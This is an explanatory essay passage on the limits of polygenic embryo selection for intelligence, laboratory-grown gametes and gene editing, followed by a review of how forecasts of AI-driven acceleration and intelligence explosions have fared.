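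Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a score available at the time, with an R² of 4.3%. They simulated embryos by combining the DNA of real people and found a gain of about 3 IQ points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five embryos, a typical number in IVF. The mathematics in the two papers is nearly the same, and most of the difference in their estimated gains comes from the accuracy of the score.

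Companies now claim higher accuracy. Nucleus Genomics offers predictions of height, eye colour and intelligence, as well as screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases (CBS News, *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, 2026). The company projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos (Radar Digital, *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, 2026). This is the gap between the best and worst embryos; by an outside estimate, the gain over an average embryo is about 5 points (Komando, *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, 2026).

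Parents who don't use the test would get an average embryo, not the worst, so the gain is about 7 points by the company's figure. If 14.3 points is the average gap between the best and worst of ten embryos, it implies an R² of about 19%, compared with about 9% for the outside estimate. In September 2026, according to Komando, the advertising industry's watchdog told Nucleus to change advertisements suggesting it could accurately pick the embryo with the highest IQ.

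Part of the disagreement is about how to treat measurement error in the tests. Herasight, another company that ranks embryos, checked its score on 4,642 pairs of British siblings who had taken a 13-question test. The score predicted differences between siblings about 88% as strongly as differences between unrelated people. By the formula, the uncorrected result implies a gain of about 6 points from choosing among ten embryos. Such a short test measures ability imprecisely, and correcting for this raises the figure to about 7. The correction is reasonable in principle, because parents care about ability rather than luck on one test. But Herasight has not published its full method for calculating the score, so outsiders cannot reproduce it.

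Scores for education lose much more of their predictive power within families. Emily Merchant of UC Davis says a recent score explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans, about 5% among siblings, and almost none among people of colour. When people from different families are compared, such a score partly reflects the homes and schools that parents provide. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* explains that scores also work best in populations similar to those that supplied the data. Most of the data come from people of European ancestry. If R² fell by three-quarters in another population, the gain would halve.

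An average gain also doesn't guarantee a gain for any one child. Karavani and colleagues studied height in 28 large families whose children had grown up. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five. The score for height was much more accurate than the score for IQ.

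IVF reduces the benefit, because the best embryo may fail to implant or survive. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, estimates that choosing from ten embryos using the best genetic score available in 2016 could add about 3 IQ points. Accounting for losses in two groups of real patients reduced the gain to 0.39 and 0.68 points. Scores have improved since then, but these losses remain. Selection may also have side effects. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by part of the team behind the 2019 study, warns that genetic tendencies towards higher IQ are correlated with risks of autism and anorexia.

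### Eggs from stem cells

The number of eggs limits ordinary embryo selection, so several groups want to grow eggs from other cells. In vitro gametogenesis turns stem cells into eggs or sperm. Stem cells can develop into many kinds of cell, and scientists can make them from skin or blood. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight treats the technique as a priority because IVF provides so few embryos.

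The technique works in mice, though inefficiently. In 2023, Katsuhiko Hayashi's team in Japan made eggs from the cells of male mice and got seven pups from 630 embryos. Scientists have also grown human cells that are at an early stage of becoming eggs or sperm. In 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University took a different approach, moving the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs and making the eggs discard about half of the chromosomes. About 9% of the 82 eggs grew into six-day embryos after fertilisation, and all of those had abnormal chromosomes. This method also uses up one donated egg for every new one, so it would not remove the shortage. By late 2026, nobody had publicly reported the birth of a child from an egg or sperm grown from stem cells.

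With an R² of 10%, selecting from a hundred embryos would raise the gain only from about 5 to about 8 points.

### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Laboratory-grown eggs and sperm would have a much larger effect if they allowed selection over several generations without waiting for anyone to grow up. *Iterated embryo selection* credits Carl Shulman with first describing the current idea in 2009. Scientists would choose the best embryos, extract stem cells, turn them into eggs and sperm within about six months, combine these into new embryos, and repeat.

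If every round added 5 points, ten rounds would take about five years and add 50 points. The real gain would probably be smaller, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation selection depends on, and the score may become less accurate as the embryos become less like the people in the original data. Scientists would also need many unrelated donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them. Branwen estimates that producing the first such embryos might cost $1 million to $100 million. The main obstacle is still making the eggs and sperm.

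Chromosome selection might achieve a large gain in a single generation, but nobody has a way to do it with human eggs and sperm. Even the best of ten embryos contains many chromosomes with low scores. If scientists could instead choose the better of each parent's two copies of every chromosome, and each copy passed on intact, the expected gain with an R² of 10% would be about 17 points, more than three times the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos.

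### Editing many genes

Gene editing changes DNA directly, so its gains would not depend on having many embryos to choose from. In 2018, the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court later imprisoned him. He had targeted a single gene, whereas thousands of variants affect IQ, most of them by a small fraction of a point.

If each successful edit added 0.2 points, matching the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos would take about 25 edits. Scientists would also have to know which variants cause the difference. A polygenic score can use a variant that has no effect itself but is often inherited with one that does, and editing the first would achieve nothing. Editing can also do serious damage. In 2020, Michael Zuccaro, Dieter Egli and colleagues tried to repair a gene in human embryos and found that cutting it often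 led to the loss of part or all of a chromosome. Anomaly, whose company would benefit from better embryo technology, says that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away", according to SynBioBeta.

### What the law allows

US law permits companies to sell embryo scores for IQ. Nucleus's test costs about $6,000 on top of IVF, according to Komando. When the 2019 study appeared, Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* noted that British clinics could screen embryos only to prevent serious diseases. British parents have since got around this by obtaining their embryos' genetic data and sending it to American companies.

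The law is stricter about the more powerful methods. British law allows clinics to use only eggs and sperm taken from a person's ovaries or testes, which rules out those grown from stem cells. Since late 2015, US budget laws have stopped the FDA from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. China made implanting edited embryos a crime after twins were born there from such embryos. Researchers in some countries can still edit embryos that nobody intends to implant, so the technique can improve without any births.

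### Objections and replies

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which represents fertility doctors, said in 2026 that clinics should not yet offer polygenic embryo tests. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) reports that professional bodies have called testing companies' promises premature and reckless, and that scientists are divided.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues that selection has limited value for traits such as IQ and height but could do more against some diseases. A small reduction in risk can keep a person below the threshold at which a disease develops, and choosing the embryo with the lowest risk score can cut the relative risk by close to half in some cases. This supports some use of embryo scores, but not the idea that selection will soon produce much better scientists.

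Other critics worry about the effects on families and society even if the tests work. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) objects that companies pressure parents to make children compete from the first moments of life. In *Optimized Offspring*, D'Agostino (2026) warns that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. Merchant doubts that the scores work well enough to create a genetic divide, and worries more that institutions will change to reflect a belief in them. In the early 20th century, the eugenics movement used similar beliefs to justify forced sterilisation.

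Supporters reply that parents already try to give their children advantages through schooling and nutrition. The philosopher Julian Savulescu (2001) argued that parents have a moral reason to choose the child who can expect the best life. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former AI safety researcher who founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, wants scientists to develop methods, including chromosome selection, that are much stronger than today's embryo tests. He argues that many more exceptionally able people could help humanity solve its hardest problems, including the dangers of advanced AI.

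Benson-Tilsen's proposal depends on inventions that do not yet exist, so small gains from current tests are weak evidence against it. A laboratory could in theory make embryos with very high scores, but that is weak evidence that the children would become exceptional scientists. The scores are based on data from people within the normal range, and nobody knows how well they predict ability far outside it.

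### Waiting for a generation to grow up

An embryo chosen in December 2026 could be born in September 2027 and earn a doctorate in science in the mid-2050s. If each new AI model took three months to train, developers could complete more than 100 generations of models in that time. Repeated selection in the laboratory would increase the gain per human generation, and the computing loop may supply AI tools that speed up the biology, but neither would shorten childhood.

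Scientists would get some results sooner, because a ten-year-old can take a cognitive test. But they might still need a decade to discover a mistake in the method, while a software company can often test a change within days.

A rough calculation shows how much this delay matters. Suppose every couple chose the best of ten embryos and their children gained 5 IQ points. Because scores follow a bell curve, with few people at the far end, this small rise in the average would multiply the number of people scoring above 145 by about 2.8. If research output rose by the same factor over a 25-year generation, it would grow by about 4% a year. US research productivity has been falling by 5% a year, so the gain would not quite keep economic growth steady, let alone accelerate it.

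Only about 2% of American babies are born through IVF. Even if all their parents chose the best of ten embryos, the number of people with an IQ above 145 would rise by less than 4% in a generation. Stronger methods could change these figures, but they would need much wider use and much larger gains.

Editing the genes of living adults would avoid the wait. In 2023, GeneSmith and kman proposed on the forum LessWrong that hundreds of genetic variants be changed in adults' brain cells. Doctors would need a safe way to deliver the editing molecules to a large share of the brain's neurons, and nobody has one. Some of the relevant genes also act mainly while the brain is developing, so changing them in an adult might have little effect.

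## Forecasts and how they have fared

AI has measurably sped up its own development for only about a year, and brain implants and genetic selection have yet to complete one cycle of their feedback loops. Claims about where these loops will lead therefore rest heavily on forecasts, some of which are now old enough to check. Good's 1965 forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century was wrong.

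### Vinge's window

In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would "be surprised" if greater-than-human intelligence was created by any of his four routes "before 2005 or after 2030." He gave specific dates because another writer, Charles Platt, had complained that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years.

No such intelligence appeared before 2005, and four years of the forecast window remain. Whether one has appeared since depends on how broad the intelligence has to be. AI has solved mathematical problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, but by Anthropic's count, Claude led only about a quarter of the company's research and development in August 2026.

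Vinge's forecast of the route to superhuman intelligence has done worse. He thought intelligence amplification would very likely be much easier than pure AI, yet AI is now far ahead of implants and biological enhancement. He also suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won such a tournament against teams that included grandmasters. For a while such teams could beat a program playing alone, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

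### Moravec's $1,000 brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected machines to lead, and based his date for matching the brain on the computing needed to match the retina. He estimated that the retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 trillion instructions a second. Moravec predicted that machines this powerful would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

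In January 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5090, a graphics card that does about 105 trillion standard arithmetic operations a second. It cost $1,999, roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. This is close to what Moravec had forecast 27 years earlier. But a graphics card is more specialised than the general-purpose computer he had in mind, and this one has 32 gigabytes of memory, about one three-thousandth of what he thought a brain-like machine would need.

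He predicted acceleration less accurately. In the late 1990s he thought computer performance was doubling every 12 months, and that the doubling time might shrink further. A $1,000 computer could then run a few hundred million instructions a second. Reaching 100 trillion by 2025 took about 18 doublings, or one every 18 months.

Moravec's forecast is also of little use for judging what the hardware can do. The AI systems that solve famous mathematical problems run in data centres, and nobody sells a humanlike robot with a $1,000 brain.

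### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that computers would pass for human in conversation by 2029. In 2005 he predicted that the Singularity would come in 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. He repeated both dates in 2024. He expects AI to come first and people to merge with it afterward, using tiny robots that will connect their brains to computers in the 2030s.

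Kurzweil's nearer predictions have a mixed record. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong later asked volunteers to grade his predictions for 2019, and they judged more than half to be clearly false. One was that a $1,000 computer would match the human brain, whose capacity Kurzweil put at 20,000 trillion calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. Computers at that price in 2019 fell short by a factor of several hundred.

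Ray Kurzweil's 2029 date for AI, which many researchers once considered absurdly early, now looks reasonable, but his forecast for implants does not. In 1999 he expected devices that improve memory and reasoning to be coming into use by 2029. Neuralink's first pivotal trial, of a device for paralysed people, will probably still be under way early that year.

Vinge and Kurzweil both expected biology to contribute, but neither gave a separate date for biologically enhanced researchers, so their records cannot show how well anyone can forecast the feedback loop from biological enhancement.

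### Odds of a threefold acceleration

Recent forecasts address narrower questions. In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 8 people with experience in AI research or forecasting, and 10 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests), about effective compute. Effective compute rises with both physical compute and better software.

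Experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

The forecasters also estimated how their answers would change if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only slightly, to 20.5%. The experts put the probability above 50% only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. With so few participants, one or two people could shift any of these medians.

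The question is still open, and the answer will depend mostly on the next two years, because any qualifying period must begin by the start of 2027. METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled does not settle it, because that study used a different scale and baseline.

### Odds that AI can build its successor

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a much higher probability for a different event: a 60% chance that a frontier model would be able to train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance by the end of 2027. He relied mainly on public evidence, including METR's time horizon, which had risen from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026.

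Like Anthropic, Clark argues that most AI research is methodical engineering. He kept the odds for 2027 low because he thinks research also needs some creativity that AI had not yet convincingly shown. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he expects to conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency.

His event could happen without any acceleration, just as Good's machine could take longer to build each successor. Forethought's 50% odds for the software loop concern whether progress would accelerate once AI does the research.

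Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) address both steps in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes Clark, prominent academics and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They tentatively extrapolate that AI will be able to do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. For the second step, they use published estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for r, the return on research effort. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The estimates of r are based on past research by people, however, and the group says the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of compute would stop the loop.

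The AI Futures Project expects the first step sooner. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the group's most bullish member had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change.

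### Surveys of AI researchers

Larger surveys give later dates. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023. Some of them assessed the argument that a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years if AI did nearly all research and development. Just over half of this group gave it at least about an even chance of being broadly right.

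According to AI Impacts, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116. The same survey a year earlier had given 2164. Because the date moved by 48 years in one year, the forecast is a weak guide to when this will happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a late 2025 survey that asked for forecasts of the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the median expert forecast. The test had only 15 problems at the time, so GPT-5.2 solved five, while the forecast for 2026 implied about two.

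In spring 2026 the panel considered artificial general intelligence, defined as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median forecast date, assuming this happens, was 2050.

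Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a harder standard than the panel's, so differing definitions cannot explain why the panel's forecast is more than twenty years later. The gap may be partly because the panel answered before AI's wave of mathematical results and METR's report. The same survey asked how long a software task AI could do with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and the experts' median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours.

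### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from several groups with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
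|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (the *AI 2027* scenario) | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
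| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd had been more bullish than most people and still gave the last event only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output so far. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of an intelligence explosion, underestimated revenue growth, but events overall have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. Todd suggests that what company leaders promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. The upper end of that range is three times the promised wait, which may be more than a slight delay.

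Todd chose which forecasts to revisit, and many of them depend on the same trend. If AI improves unexpectedly fast at reasoning, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low, and those errors are closer to one large surprise than to several independent ones.

### Why underestimates do not confirm acceleration

Forecasts can fall further short every year even when the growth rate stays constant. Suppose a measure of a technology starts at 100 and doubles every year, but a forecaster expects it to grow by 40% a year. After one year, the forecast is 140 and the actual figure is 200. After three years, the forecast is 274 and the actual figure is 800.

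Todd's explanation of his own mistakes fits this pattern. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and his forecasts became more accurate once he had adjusted to it, by the end of 2025.

A better sign of acceleration would be forecasts that prove too slow even though they already use the latest growth rate. The closest example is the AI Futures Project's forecast. Its model already included AI speeding up AI research, but in August even the most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would make progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report that AI did speed up progress this much at Anthropic.

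How surprising the result is depends on how accurate that report is. At the low end of METR's range, an overall speedup of 1.3 times, AI would account for a speedup of only about 1.2 times. When a model gives an outcome a 4% chance and a very uncertain measurement suggests that it happened, either could be wrong, but Lifland and colleagues mostly blame the model.

Even a real acceleration might depend on growing numbers of chips and staff. Forecasts of test scores and revenue do not separate the effect of this growth from the effect of AI on research. Good and Kurzweil made the opposite mistake from recent forecasters, so the errors of the past 18 months do not show which way future forecasts will err.

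Politics is harder to forecast than technology. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots that write notes to themselves while reasoning and then become agents, but wrongly expected the internet to split into separate ideological networks. *AI 2027* also predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, which has not happened. The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it leaves out politics, which such forecasters have found hardest to predict.

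### What AI developers know and what they stand to gain

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research. Academics more often expected major obstacles, such as the difficulty of recognising a groundbreaking idea before anyone has tested it.

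Company researchers can use unreleased models and see how much of their own work those models do. One researcher told Field's team that colleagues had seen earlier objections to rapid progress proved wrong. Unreleased models were also important to METR's conclusion about Anthropic, so people inside the companies could have had good reasons to expect acceleration months before outsiders did. Todd's finding that company leaders' forecasts came closest is consistent with this, although leaders also control some of what they forecast, such as when a product comes out.

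The same people gain if investors expect rapid progress, and several interviewees thought AI companies had an incentive to exaggerate. Beliefs also affect who works at these companies. If researchers who expect an intelligence explosion are more likely to join, agreement among a thousand employees is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people chosen at random.

Academics have incentives too. Some told Field and colleagues that their peers reward scepticism and that anyone who raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot. Companies also do not always gain by making progress look fast, since a higher figure in Anthropic's August risk report would have crossed the threshold in its own safety policy.

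Concern about AI can also influence forecasts, since people who want a slowdown have reason to emphasise how soon the danger might arrive. Lifland and colleagues use their forecast to argue for an urgent pause. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.
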